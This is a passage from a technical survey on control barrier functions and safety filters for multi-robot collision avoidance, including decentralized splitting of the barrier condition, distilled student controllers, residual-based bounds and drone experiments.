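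The idea of dividing the condition among the robots is older than its use in distillation. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, developed it for safety filters on acceleration-controlled robots. Their barrier function is

h = √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(d − D)) − (speed of approach),

where d is the distance between the robots, D the distance they must keep, and aᵢ and aⱼ their greatest accelerations. It is nonnegative when the two can still stop approaching each other in time by braking together. With the arena's 6 m/s² each, robots that approach at a combined 4 m/s need 0.67 m. The resulting barrier condition is linear in the two accelerations, so it also splits into a share for each robot. To check its share, a robot must measure its neighbour's velocity but does not need to know the neighbour's next acceleration.

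### How far a robot has to see

A robot cannot check its half for a neighbour it does not see. This is harmless if the neighbour is so far away that no allowed action could violate the half. The arena's limit of 2 m/s along each axis permits up to 2.83 m/s along a diagonal. A neighbour beyond the sensing radius R has h > R − 0.5, so the half holds for every action if

½α(R − 0.5) ≥ 2.83, or R ≥ 0.5 + 2 · 2.83/3 ≈ 2.39 m.

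The velocity-controlled student controllers in Gadipudi and colleagues' work have a sensing radius of 2.5 m, which is just enough. Splitting the condition between two robots doesn't increase the radius they need, because robots approaching each other at full speed reach the limit of the undivided condition at the same distance. Obstacles don't move, so a robot can use all of αh for them and only needs to sense their surfaces from about 1.2 m away.

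A larger gain shortens the required radius. With α = 6 per second, it is 1.44 m, but the robots then slow down later and more sharply. For acceleration-controlled robots, the radius must also cover their braking distance.

The calculation assumes that a robot sees everything within R. In the arena, two robots on opposite sides of the smallest obstacle can be as little as 1.1 m apart and would not see each other with a camera or laser scanner. If they leave the obstacle on the same side, each may already be going faster than its half allows when the other comes into view. The certificate would need an extra rule, such as a lower speed near the edges of obstacles.

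### Caution and deadlock

A robot that doesn't know its neighbour's intentions has to be more careful than the teacher. Suppose one robot follows another that drives away at 2 m/s, with their centres 0.6 m apart. The undivided condition lets the follower match that speed. Its half of the condition limits it to 0.15 m/s towards the leader, even though the gap is growing. The follower can reach 2 m/s only when the leader is 1.83 m ahead, so a column of robots at full speed is more than three times as long as the 0.5 m limit requires. Two robots can divide αh unequally, or the leader can commit to keep moving and leave the follower a larger share, but both must know the arrangement.

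Robots can also stop permanently. If two of them meet head-on and each drives straight at its goal as fast as its half of the constraint allows, h shrinks by 15% per step. It falls from 0.4 m to below 1 cm in about 1.2 s, leaving the robots facing each other, practically at rest. The certificate still holds, but neither robot will reach its goal. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analyses such states for controllers that use CBFs and finds that each robot's pull towards its goal exactly balances the push of its safety constraints, and that these states lie on the boundary of the safe set.

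Robots can also deadlock under a centralized filter that looks one step ahead. A central coordinator could tell one robot to give way, but local controllers need a rule. Wang and colleagues have each robot detect deadlock and then step aside in a consistent direction. In their method, if no action satisfies all of a robot's shares of the collision-avoidance constraints at once, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

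More recent methods are designed to interfere less. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) has robots make small adjustments to their motion before they reach a doorway or an intersection. It describes doing this optimally without a coordinator as an open problem. In *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025), each robot activates its deadlock resolution only when necessary.

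A student can learn such a rule from its teacher. Gadipudi and colleagues produce their training labels by filtering a controller that always sidesteps clockwise. In their most crowded training setting, students with local sensing reached 93 to 95% of their goals, compared with 95% for the filter, so having less information made little difference there.

### When a robot breaks its half

The split certificate assumes that both robots in a pair follow the rule. If robot j ignores it, robot i's half only requires robot i to be backing away at 0.3 m/s by the time they touch. If robot j keeps coming at more than 0.3 m/s, it will hit robot i even if robot i does exactly what its half requires. Acceleration-controlled robots have a similar problem. If two of them approach at a combined 4 m/s and only one brakes, it needs 1.33 m instead of 0.67 m. Pairs without the faulty robot stay certified as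 long as both members can keep their halves, but a robot that has to retreat from the faulty one may be unable to do so.

If robot i took responsibility for the whole condition and treated its neighbour as a moving obstacle, it would have to allow for the neighbour changing speed instantly, as a velocity-controlled robot can. To be safe against an approach at 2.83 m/s, robot i would have to begin backing away at a distance of 1.44 m. If every robot did this, the team would hardly get across the arena, and a single robot could still be trapped against a wall.

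Two robots running the same distilled network may well break the rule at the same time. If the network errs in a head-on meeting, each robot makes the mirror image of the other's mistake, and the two violations add up. In one of Gadipudi and colleagues' 18 flights with small drones, two drones met in a narrow opening and their commanded positions converged until they touched.

### Students that sample or exchange messages

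Some recent student controllers recover part of the missing coordination without a safety rule. In *CoDiMAD*, Tao, Xin and colleagues (2026) distil a teacher with global information into a diffusion model, so each robot samples one of the teacher's possible actions. They calculate that if the teacher takes one action with probability p and otherwise takes another a distance Δ away, a student trained on squared error misses the nearer action by min(p, 1 − p)·Δ.

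The tests used teams of three simulated robots, each with a memory of its past observations. When the robots had to explore an arena together, a student trained on squared error had 10.37 collisions per episode, the diffusion student 0.55 and the teacher 0.42. When they had to push a heavy box to a goal, the success rate was 6.5% for the squared-error student, 72.2% for the diffusion student and 98.2% for the teacher.

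Sampling solves the averaging problem, but robots can still choose incompatible actions because each one samples separately. Memory may help robots notice and correct their choices when they have picked incompatible sides. Without memory, collisions in the exploration task rose from 0.55 to 0.81 per episode. Collisions also rose with team size, to 4.63 with nine robots, but Tao and colleagues kept the arena the same size, so it was also more crowded. The teacher in this case also collides, so it has no safety guarantee to transfer.

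Robots can get the missing information from messages. If every robot sent its intended velocity to its neighbours before each step, each robot would know w, and the lower bound for a single pair would be zero. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026), the students learn what to send. Each robot sees only its nearest neighbour, combines the messages it receives, and generates a short sequence of actions, but carries out only the first.

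In simulations with four robots that exchanged messages, 97% of the robots reached their goals without a collision. Without messages, 31% did, partly because the robots could see so little. Student controllers trained with four robots had a 92% success rate in teams of eight. When two of the four robots ignored the others, the students' success rate fell to 80%, compared with 90% for the teacher, which sees all robots.

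If messages stop arriving, a robot can continue with its previous action sequence. In one example, four robots still reached their goals when messages were missing 75% of the time, but at 95% only one did. The student controllers also steered four real robots past each other as they swapped places diagonally. Koirala and Campbell used no separate safety module, and they offer no proof of collision avoidance. For a certificate, it would be safer to use messages only to choose which side to pass on and how fast to go, within the limits set by each robot's half of the barrier condition. A lost message would then delay the robots but could not cause a collision.

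### Three drones carrying one load

*Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (Agarwal, Alonso-Mora and Sun, 2025) distills a centralized planner much like the MPC considered here. Three drones carry a 1.4 kg load on cables 1 m long. Ten times a second, the planner computes the motion of all three drones and the load, with a hard constraint that keeps the drones at least 1 m apart. Each student controller receives the state of its own drone, the position and orientation of the load, and the path the load should follow over the next two seconds. It does not receive the states of the other drones, but the load's motion carries some information about what they are doing.

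The student copies the teacher's whole two-second plan, not only its first action. The network predicts positions and computes velocities and accelerations as their derivatives, so the three are consistent with each other. Agarwal and colleagues trained it in simulation with 20 rounds of DAgger and applied random forces to the load in the last five. Training took 80 minutes on a laptop.

The student and the teacher were each tested in two real flights along the figure of eight used in training. The load's position error was 0.377 m with the student and 0.171 m with the teacher, while its orientation error was about 9° with the student and 10° with the teacher. The student did worse on unfamiliar paths. In simulation, its position error on a larger figure of eight was 0.707 m, compared with 0.192 m for the teacher.

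The teacher's separation constraint did not carry over to the student. The drones occasionally came closer than 1 m in the real flights, though never closer than 0.8 m. An earlier version of the student kept them apart in simulation, but in real flight they drifted together until a safety module switched them off at 0.4 m. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to noise in the estimate of the load's orientation, which was absent from the student's training, and solved it by measuring the load with motion capture. Even then, two simulated drones came too close on a figure of eight in which the load had to turn with the direction of travel, and the module intervened again. The module still depends on central information because it compares the positions of all the drones.

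Agarwal and colleagues state that the students have no hard guarantee against collisions, and they suggest adding sensors so that the drones can detect each other. The split barrier condition would then apply to the drones. Without such sensors, one could perhaps assign each drone its own region of space relative to the load, with 1 m between regions. A drone could use its own position and the load's to check that it stays in its region, much as a robot in the arena checks its half of the barrier condition. But the regions would have to leave the drones enough room to turn the load, and an error in the load's estimated orientation would shift the regions.

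## Checking the student's own actions against the barrier condition

Because a student can be safe without matching its teacher, it makes sense to test its actions against the barrier condition itself. For velocity-controlled robots, the student's CBF residual for one constraint is

ν(x) = max(0, −αh(x) − ḣ(x, π(x))).

Computing the residual takes the distance h, its gradient and the student's action, but no optimization. If two robots 0.6 m apart approach each other at 0.5 m/s, the condition with α = 3 per second allows only 0.3 m/s, so the residual is 0.2 m/s. The strict certificate requires a residual of zero for every constraint at every state in the safe set. Gadipudi and colleagues do not reach zero, but they train their students to keep the residual small and prove a bound on the harm it can do.

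### Why the filter cannot simply be switched off

During training, a centralized filter corrects the students' proposed joint action at every step by solving a quadratic program (an optimization with a quadratic objective and linear constraints), so velocity-controlled robots never collide. For three robots, the filter takes 0.3 ms, less than the 0.6 ms per robot that the trained network needs. Computing time is therefore a reason to remove the filter only in large teams, while the reason in small teams is that the filter needs every robot's state and proposed action.

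The filter hides the consequences of bad proposals. Suppose a robot is at the edge of the safe set in front of a wall. Whether it proposes to drive at the wall at 0.5 m/s or 2 m/s, the filter stops it, and it earns the same reward. A method that learns from proposals and rewards therefore gets no signal favoring a proposal to stop.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with a single velocity-controlled robot among obstacles. A student trained with the filter succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 test scenes with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. A student trained and tested without a filter succeeded in 51.4%, so removing the filter after training was worse than never using one.

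Their remedy is to subtract two terms from the reward: the residual of the proposed action and a penalty that grows with the filter's correction. Success without the filter then rose to 92.7%. Most of this improvement came from the reward, since a student trained with the new reward but no filter reached 91.9%. The gap between these two students was larger when training included random disturbances, at 91.7% against 87.6%. A humanoid robot trained with the method also walked around obstacles without a filter, even when its commands pointed straight at them.

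Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it assumes the controller already satisfies the barrier condition in continuous time, and bounds what the controller loses by acting in discrete steps. It does not show that a learned student satisfies the condition.

### Training on near-collisions that never happened

Gadipudi and colleagues change the data instead of the reward. Their student learns only from the actions that the filter let through. They train it with implicit Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the recorded data. This method fits the student to the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. In the wall example, the recorded action is the stop, whatever the robot proposed.

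The recorded data still lack near-collisions. To fill this gap, they make up such states and ask the filter what to do there, a step they call off-support safety-filter distillation. Each training update draws 256 joint states:

- 40% are synthetic states with robots within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or one another, and heading towards it;
- 30% are recorded states;
- 30% are recorded states with random shifts, typically 0.3 m in each coordinate of a robot's position.

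At each state, the filter corrects the action proposed by the clockwise-sidestepping controller, and the corrected action becomes the student's training label. Training also directly penalizes the part of the student's action that violates its share of the barrier condition.

Unlike in DAgger, the unfiltered student never controls a robot during training, so it can learn without crashing any robots. However, the engineer has to guess which states the student will visit.

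Distilling a CBF filter is an older idea. In *Training Neural Network Controllers Using Control Barrier Functions*, Yaghoubi, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2020) trained a network to imitate such a filter for a simulated boat that had to pass five circular obstacles in wind. They needed eleven iterations of a DAgger-style method and left the proof of safety to future work.

### From the training loss to the distance between robots

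Gadipudi and colleagues' proof starts from the distillation loss ℒ. This is the squared difference between the student's action and the label, averaged over robots and states, with actions measured as fractions of the maximum u_max. For n moving robots, the label error of the whole team, e(x) = ‖π(x) − κ(x)‖, therefore satisfies

average of e² = n·u_max²·ℒ.

Here κ is the filter, acting as teacher. The next step turns the label error into a residual. Under velocity control, ḣ is the gradient of h multiplied by the joint action, so replacing the label with the student's action lowers ḣ by at most ‖∇h‖·e. If ν_κ is the label's own residual, then

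ν(x) ≤ ‖∇h‖·e(x) + ν_κ(x).

The gradient has length 1 for an obstacle or wall and √2 for a pair of robots, because both robots' errors affect the gap. If two robots each err by 0.1 m/s towards the other, e is 0.14 m/s and the gap shrinks 0.2 m/s faster. Inside the safe set, the filter's labels satisfy every condition, so ν_κ is zero. An error that moves a robot sideways or away from danger increases e but not ν, which is why the residual is often much smaller than the label error.

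Finally, the residual bounds h itself. Distance is a convex function of position, so as in the exact discrete-time condition,

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)·h(now) − Δt·ν(now).

Applying this repeatedly gives

h(t) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵗ·h(0) − Δt·[ν(t−1) + (1 − αΔt)·ν(t−2) + (1 − αΔt)²·ν(t−3) + …].

A violation costs Δt·ν when it happens, and its effect then fades. With α = 3 per second and steps of 0.05 s, it loses 15% per step, so about a tenth is left after 14 steps. If the residual never exceeds some ν̄, the weights add up to at most 1/(αΔt), and a team that starts in the safe set satisfies

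h(t) ≥ −ν̄/α

however long the run lasts. The reason is that the condition gets stricter as the robots get closer. At h = −ν̄/α it requires them to separate at ν̄, and a student that falls short by ν̄ holds its distance instead of losing more.

Two robots that start at h = 0 with the 0.2 m margin collide only if h falls below −0.2, so a residual that always stays below αρ = 0.6 m/s never causes a collision. With a constant residual of 0.9 m/s, the bound is −0.3·(1 − 0.85ᵗ). It reaches −0.187 m after six steps and −0.204 m after seven, so it allows a collision after 0.35 s. Using up the margin in one step would take a residual of 4 m/s, which equals the closing speed of two robots driving at each other at 2 m/s each. Gadipudi and colleagues give obstacles a margin of only 0.075 m, which lowers the safe limit to 0.225 m/s. At 0.9 m/s, the bound for obstacles allows a collision after two steps.

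The bound on h does not depend on how far the student has strayed from the teacher's path. Even if the team ends up in a completely different formation, h stays above the bound as long as the residual is small there too. Compounding error can still break this condition, because the theorem prevents small violations from adding up but does not prevent the student from reaching states where its violations are large.

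### Results without the filter

The clearest evidence that the synthetic states help comes from training acceleration-controlled robots with parts of the method removed. Each result below covers 300 episodes without a filter. All students had local sensing and trained with three robots and four obstacles.

| Training | Three robots, four obstacles: collisions / goals reached | Sixteen robots, two obstacles: collisions / goals reached |
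|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0.0% / 93.4% | 7.0% / 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% / 93.2% | 2.0% / 92.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning only | 8.0% / 99.9% | 100% / 99.9% |
| Soft actor-critic and distillation | 0.0% / 95.4% | 13.0% / 99.6% |
| Soft actor-critic only | 98.3% / 100% | 100% / 99.7% |

Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns from the proposed actions, failed by itself, as the wall example suggests. Distillation removed the collisions on the training scenes with either learning method. With sixteen robots, distillation alone was safest, though fewer robots reached their goals.

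The weight of the distillation loss can affect collision rates even when the training scenes show no difference. Gadipudi and colleagues tried weights of 10, 25, 50 and 100. With three robots, no student had a collision at any weight, and the lowest weight looked best because 97.9% of robots reached their goals. With sixteen robots, the lowest weight was the worst, with collisions in 36.0% of episodes, compared with 18.3%, 7.0% and 1.3% at weights of 25, 50 and 100.

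Students trained with three robots ran unchanged in teams of up to twenty. Their network uses attention to combine information about any number of neighbours and obstacles into a vector of fixed size, so its parameter count does not depend on team size. When robots started on a circle and crossed it, collisions occurred only in teams of more than twelve. Most of these collisions were with obstacles, where the margin is smallest.

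Students that observed the whole scene did worse than those with local sensing. With three robots and four obstacles, they collided in 7.3% of episodes under velocity control and 8.3% under acceleration control, always with an obstacle. They cut through narrow gaps where the local students waited. Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the local students also had a different network, which used attention. When they trained that network with an unlimited sensing radius under acceleration control, it had no collisions in the same setting, so the network may explain the difference better than the sensing does.

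Gadipudi and colleagues also compared their method with the reward-based method of Yang and colleagues. With one velocity-controlled robot, the two were about equally safe. With three acceleration-controlled robots and local sensing, the reward-based students collided in 22.7% of episodes with two obstacles and 44.0% with four. With four obstacles, only 11.4% of robots reached their goals. Turning the training filter back on barely raised that share, so the reward itself had probably taught the robots to keep away from everything. However, Gadipudi and colleagues had to adapt the reward-based method to teams. They also replaced its original learning algorithm with soft actor-critic and chose the weight of the safety reward from three values, with one training run each. A more careful adaptation might do better.

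In the hardware tests, the acceleration-controlled students flew small drones. The flight area was the arena scaled to 37.5% of its size, and each manoeuvre took twice as long. Motion capture supplied the positions and a laptop computed the actions. Eight flights used students that observed the whole scene and ten used students with local sensing, including two flights with five drones. Seventeen of the eighteen flights ended without contact. In those, the drones' centres stayed at least 0.18 m apart, whereas their propellers would touch at 0.13 m. The exception was the collision in a narrow opening mentioned earlier. The drones stayed within 2.4 cm of their commanded positions almost all the time, so the collision was the student's error.

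The obstacles were stacks of buckets, and the students received an enlarged radius for them to allow for tracking errors and drone size. In four flights, a drone's disc overlapped one of these enlarged obstacles, which would count as a collision in the simulated arena. No propeller came within 3 cm of a bucket, so the enlargement provided the safety here. One contact in eighteen flights is also too little data to estimate the true rate precisely. If the flights were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 27%.

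### An audit of 75 students

To check the theory, Gadipudi and colleagues recreated the training states for each of 75 students, 21 velocity-controlled and 54 acceleration-controlled. They recorded label errors and residuals on those states, then ran each student for 100 episodes without a filter and recorded both again.

The inequality between label error and residual held in all 68 million cases, and the one between residual and h held in all 28 million. The velocity-controlled students had 724 collisions, and before each one a weighted sum of residuals exceeded the margin. These relationships are theorems, so the agreement mainly confirms that the code matches the mathematics.

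Among the velocity-controlled students, those with lower training loss tended to have fewer collisions, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean that the two orderings were identical). The residual on the training states predicted collisions about as well, with a correlation of 0.88. The residuals in deployment are a less reliable test, as a few of the velocity-controlled students show. Label errors and residuals are root-mean-square values in m/s.

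| Student | Robots / obstacles | Training loss | Label error in deployment | Residual in deployment | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, local sensing | 5 / 4 | 0.012 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.7% |
| The same, larger team | 16 / 2 | 0.012 | 1.70 | 0.17 | 16.3% |
| Distilled, full observation | 8 / 4 | 0.083 | 1.46 | 0.13 | 10.7% |
| Soft actor-critic only | 3 / 4 | 0.938 | 3.47 | 0.13 | 100% |
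| Reward-based (CBF-RL) | 3 / 4 | 1.459 | 3.39 | 0.04 | 22.0% |

With eight robots, the student trained with soft actor-critic had the same average residual as the distilled student but collided in every episode. The reward-based student had a lower residual than the best distilled one and collided about thirty times as often. A short run of large residuals is enough for a collision, and averaging over a whole episode can hide it. The average falls further if robots spend most of an episode far from danger, as the reward-based ones may have done.

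When the team grew from five to sixteen robots, the label error rose from 0.40 to 1.70 m/s. Part of the increase comes from adding up the error over more robots, but the error per robot also rose, from 0.18 to about 0.43 m/s. The training loss is 0.012 in both rows because it comes from the same student on the same training states, so it cannot show that the larger team is less safe.

### What the probability bound is worth

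The rule that every residual must stay below αρ needs a maximum over all the states the team will visit, which samples cannot supply. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore also derive a bound from averages. A collision requires the weighted sum of past residuals to exceed the margin. If the mean squared residual is at most m at every step, the mean square of this sum is at most m/α². By Markov's inequality, a quantity with mean square s exceeds ρ with probability at most s/ρ². For a single constraint, therefore,

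probability of a collision at a given step ≤ m/(αρ)² ≤ C·m_train/(αρ)²,

where m_train is the mean squared residual on the training states and C is the constant from the coverage assumption. The proof does not need the full assumption. It is enough that the mean squared residual in deployment is at most C times that in training.

Gadipudi and colleagues measured this ratio on the training scenes and found values of at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls and up to 8 for pairs of velocity-controlled robots. A value below 1 means that the training states are harder than those in deployment, as one would hope, since they were chosen to be near-collisions.

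C can only be measured by running the student without the filter and recording its residuals. Those recordings already give m, so the bound follows without C or the training loss. A value of C measured in one setting also doesn't carry over to another. When the team grew from five to sixteen robots, the mean squared residual rose by a factor of about (0.17/0.05)² ≈ 12 while m_train stayed the same, so C must have grown by roughly the same factor.

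The numbers are also too large to be of use. For the five-robot student, the residual on the training states was 0.05 m/s. For an obstacle or wall, with C = 0.83 and αρ = 0.225 m/s, the bound is

0.83 · 0.05²/0.225² ≈ 4.1% per step.

For a pair, with C = 8 and αρ = 0.6 m/s, the bound is about 5.6% per step. The audit lists only the larger of the two groups' residuals, so the figure for either the pair or the obstacle may be too high. Summed over an episode, the bound passes 100% after 18 to 25 steps, about one second, and after 1,000 steps it reaches 4,100% for the obstacle and 5,600% for the pair. No probability can exceed 100%, so these totals are uninformative. In the audit, this student collided in 0.7% of episodes.

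The residual would have to fall to about 0.8 mm/s, roughly one-sixtieth of its value, to bring the bound for one obstacle below 1% per episode. That would cover only one of the 50 constraints in a system of five robots, four obstacles and four walls.

The bound is even looser when computed from the training loss instead of the residual. The label error on the training states was 0.49 m/s, and with C = 1 the bound for an obstacle is (0.49/0.225)² ≈ 4.7 after a single step. Counting only the error of the robot next to the obstacle still leaves a bound of 95%. At the losses Gadipudi and colleagues achieved, the training loss does not certify safety, although they write that it "certifies the safety of the filter-free policy". The inequality explains why the loss is a good guide for choosing between students, but the evidence that their students are safe comes from the test episodes.

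### Acceleration control uses up the margin

For acceleration-controlled robots, Gadipudi and colleagues prove a similar bound with two nested recursions, one for ψ₁ and one for h. If the robots start at rest and the residual of the high-order condition never exceeds ν̄ (now in m/s²), then

h(t) ≥ −ν̄/(α₁α₂(1 + α₁Δt)) − Γ.

With α₁ = 2, α₂ = 4 and steps of 0.05 s, the first term is ν̄/8.8. The second term, Γ, arises from acting in discrete steps near curved obstacles, and it remains even if the residual is always zero. A robot that passes a round obstacle in a straight line gains distance from it, so the high-order condition allows the robot to steer inwards. Because the action stays fixed for a whole step, the condition allows slightly too much steering.

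Γ grows quickly with speed. At 2 m/s, the formula gives 0.44 m for the smallest obstacles in the arena and 0.14 m for the largest, both more than the 0.1 m margin. Near the smallest obstacles, a robot would have to stay below about 1 m/s for Γ to fit inside the margin, and that would leave almost none of the margin for the student's errors.

The formula is only slightly pessimistic, according to a simulation by Gadipudi and colleagues. In the worst sideways approaches, robots lost 0.08 to 0.10 m of clearance, nearly the whole margin, though head-on approaches lost none. A larger margin would help, as would a shorter control step, since Γ shrinks roughly in proportion to the step. The proof does not cover the students that flew on the drones or ran in teams of twenty, and only tests support their safety.

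The residual is also harder to interpret on the synthetic states. In some of them, a robot approaches so fast that no permitted acceleration satisfies the condition, so even the filter's label violates it. On the synthetic states, every acceleration-controlled student trained with distillation had a residual of 1.15 to 1.25 m/s², regardless of its training loss, and the labels' own violations accounted for most of it.

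### When the teacher is an MPC

The inequality ν ≤ ‖∇h‖·e + ν_κ holds for any teacher, but ν_κ is zero only if the teacher satisfies the barrier condition, which an ordinary MPC may not do. In the earlier wall example, a provably safe MPC had a residual of 1.7 m/s at h = 0.1 m, and a student that copied it exactly (e = 0) would have the same residual. If the engineer knows only that the residual can reach 1.7 m/s, the bound is h ≥ −0.57 m, and 0.57 m is far larger than any margin in the arena.

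The step-by-step inequality is tight here. It gives h(next) ≥ 0.85 · 0.1 − 0.05 · 1.7 = 0, the edge of the safe set, which is where the robot stops. The bound becomes loose when a maximum or an average replaces the individual residuals. If the teacher brakes this late in 1% of the training states and has no residual elsewhere, its root-mean-square residual is 0.17 m/s. For a student that copies it perfectly, the probability bound for an obstacle is then 57% per step with C = 1. More training cannot lower it, since training reduces only e.

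Labels from an MPC also take longer to compute. Each training step in the arena needs 512 labels. At 0.4 ms each, the filter computes them in about 0.2 s, but an MPC that takes 20 ms per solution would need 10 s. The MPC also needs soft constraints, because many of the synthetic states will lie outside its feasible set.

An engineer can remove ν_κ by making the barrier condition a constraint of the MPC. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Meinert, Baldauf et al., 2026) takes this approach with a simulated spacecraft that has to fly around another without entering a sphere of 10 m radius, then approach it inside a narrow cone. The barrier function subtracts a braking distance to account for the limited thrust. The teacher satisfies the barrier condition at every planned step, with a small allowance for discretization. An MPC with only the distance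 constraint reached states where it could not avoid the sphere with the thrust available.

Meinert and colleagues also add the squared residual to the training loss, which penalizes the student only when it violates the condition. They collect data in five DAgger rounds, in which the teacher gradually hands over control to the student. Across 50 simulated runs, students trained this way had smaller residuals and needed less correction from a run-time safety filter than students trained for the same number of rounds on imitation alone. The filter stayed on, so the comparison does not show that such a student is safe without it. A student trained by plain imitation without DAgger, and run without the filter, left the approach cone.

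Replacing the distance function with the optimal slack cost also removes ν_κ if the teacher uses the softened, tightened constraints. But the inequality used to show that violations fade requires the distance function to be convex, and the slack cost is generally not convex when the team can pass an obstacle on either side. A new proof would have to start from a bound on how much an error in the action can raise the slack cost.

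### From sampled residuals to every state

A strict certificate needs a bound on the residual between the sampled states as well as at them. Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, prove one for a teacher that satisfies a stricter barrier condition than necessary. Suppose the student's error is at most M at every training state, its output changes by at most L times the change in the state, and every state near the edge of the safe set is within a distance r of a training state. The student then keeps the team in the slightly larger set

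h ≥ −(L·r + M)²/(2αφ),

where φ is a robustness setting of the teacher. The engineer also has to raise the teacher's other robustness settings in line with r.

The proof needs training states only near the edge of the safe set, because a team cannot leave the set without crossing it. This removes one dimension from the grid. For a single constraint and three velocity-controlled robots, the number of states at a spacing of 3 cm falls from 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for the whole arena to about 4 × 10¹², which is still far too many to label.

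Cosner and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated pendulum and a simulated car whose students used camera images. Both systems stayed inside the original safe set in every run, even where they moved quite differently from the teacher. But they acknowledge that the car teacher's robustness settings were probably much smaller than the proof requires, because the necessary Lipschitz constants were hard to estimate and would likely have made the teacher too cautious.

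A verification program could instead search a whole region for a state with a positive residual. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) points out that deciding whether a neural network violates such a property anywhere in a region is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

It may be easier to build a student that cannot violate the condition. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025) write in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* that a network approximating a safe controller may still break the constraints at some states. A network with a layer that enforces the constraints satisfies them everywhere by construction, but its output may no longer be smooth. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) follows this approach and trains the controller together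 with the function that serves as the gain α, so no quadratic program has to run during deployment.

In the arena, such a layer could enforce each robot's half of the barrier condition for every neighbour it senses. A robot that stands still satisfies its half for every neighbour as long as every h is nonnegative. But if a disturbance pushes a robot into the margins of two neighbours on opposite sides, it must move left to satisfy one condition and right to satisfy the other, and no layer can satisfy both.

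## Correcting the student with a filter while it runs

A student that sometimes violates the barrier condition can still steer a robot safely if a safety filter corrects its actions to satisfy the condition before the robot carries them out.

### The quadratic program

At each control step, the filter receives the student's proposed action π(x), the measured state x and the barrier functions of all pairs, obstacles and walls. It looks for the action u that minimizes

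‖u − π(x)‖²

while satisfying the action limits and, for every h, the barrier condition ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0. The robots carry out the result. Under velocity control ḣ is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program. If any action satisfies all the constraints, exactly one of them is closest to the proposal, and a proposal that already satisfies them passes through unchanged. For acceleration-controlled robots, the high-order condition takes the place of the barrier condition.

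If only one obstacle matters and the action limits don't interfere, a formula gives the filter's correction. Suppose a velocity-controlled robot is 0.2 m from the edge of the safe set in front of an obstacle, and the student's action would move it toward the obstacle at 2 m/s and sideways at 0.5 m/s. With α = 3 per second, the robot may approach at 0.6 m/s, so the residual is 1.4 m/s. The filter subtracts this residual from the approach speed and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) derives the same kind of correction for an acceleration-controlled drone, the smallest sufficient push directly away from the obstacle.

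The proof of forward invariance requires only that the applied action satisfy the barrier condition at every state the team visits, which the filter's output does by construction. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the student's approximation error or training coverage, and it holds even for a student in a formation it has never seen or a network with random weights. The student can still drift into unfamiliar states, where its bad proposals may delay the team but won't make it unsafe.

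### What the guarantee depends on

The proof needs five other things:

- a valid CBF, so that some allowed action satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set;
- a model that gives the correct ḣ;
- accurate measurements of the state;
- a quadratic program that has a solution at every step;
- a loop fast enough that the measured state is still roughly true when the action takes effect.

Errors in the model, the measurements or the timing all use up the safety margin, and the filter leaves almost no margin to begin with. In Rahmadiansah's simulations, the filtered drone came within 0.000 to 0.001 m of the edge of the safe set. Without the filter, it went more than 1.4 m past the edge.

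The effect of delay can be calculated for two velocity-controlled robots in the arena that drive at each other at 2 m/s each. If their filters use positions that are one control step old, the robots still stop before h reaches zero. If the positions are 0.2 s old, the robots slow down too late, h falls to about −0.24 m, and they collide.

Hirshberg, Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Safety Considerations in Deep Control Policies with Safety Barrier Certificates Under Uncertainty*, added a filter that accounts for sensing errors to an imitation-trained student that raced a simulated drone through gates using camera images. A second network estimated the next gate's position, and the filter treated every position within an assumed error of that estimate as occupied. This version had the best safety rates, especially on the most difficult tracks. But drones that started close to a gate's pole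 usually hit it, with or without a filter. Hirshberg and colleagues suspect the estimates were off by more than the assumed error, in which case the guarantee did not apply.

### A robot that cannot stop in time

A robot that drives at 2 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s² needs

2²/(2·6) ≈ 0.33 m

to stop. Suppose it is heading for a wall and is 0.2 m from the edge of the safe set. By the distance function its position is safe, yet it will overshoot the edge by 0.13 m even under full braking. The high-order condition with gains of 2 and 4 demands 12 − 8·0.2 = 10.4 m/s² of braking, so the quadratic program has no solution.

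At this speed the program already becomes infeasible at 0.75 m, although the robot could still stop from anywhere beyond 0.33 m. Between these distances the robot has a safe action, and only the choice of barrier condition rules it out. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) separates the two kinds of infeasibility and finds that doubling the gain when the program first fails helps only temporarily. The same happens in the arena. At 0.42 m, raising both gains to 8 cuts the required braking from 8.6 to 5.1 m/s², but if the robot brakes only as hard as the condition requires, the requirement exceeds 6 m/s² again within 0.03 s.

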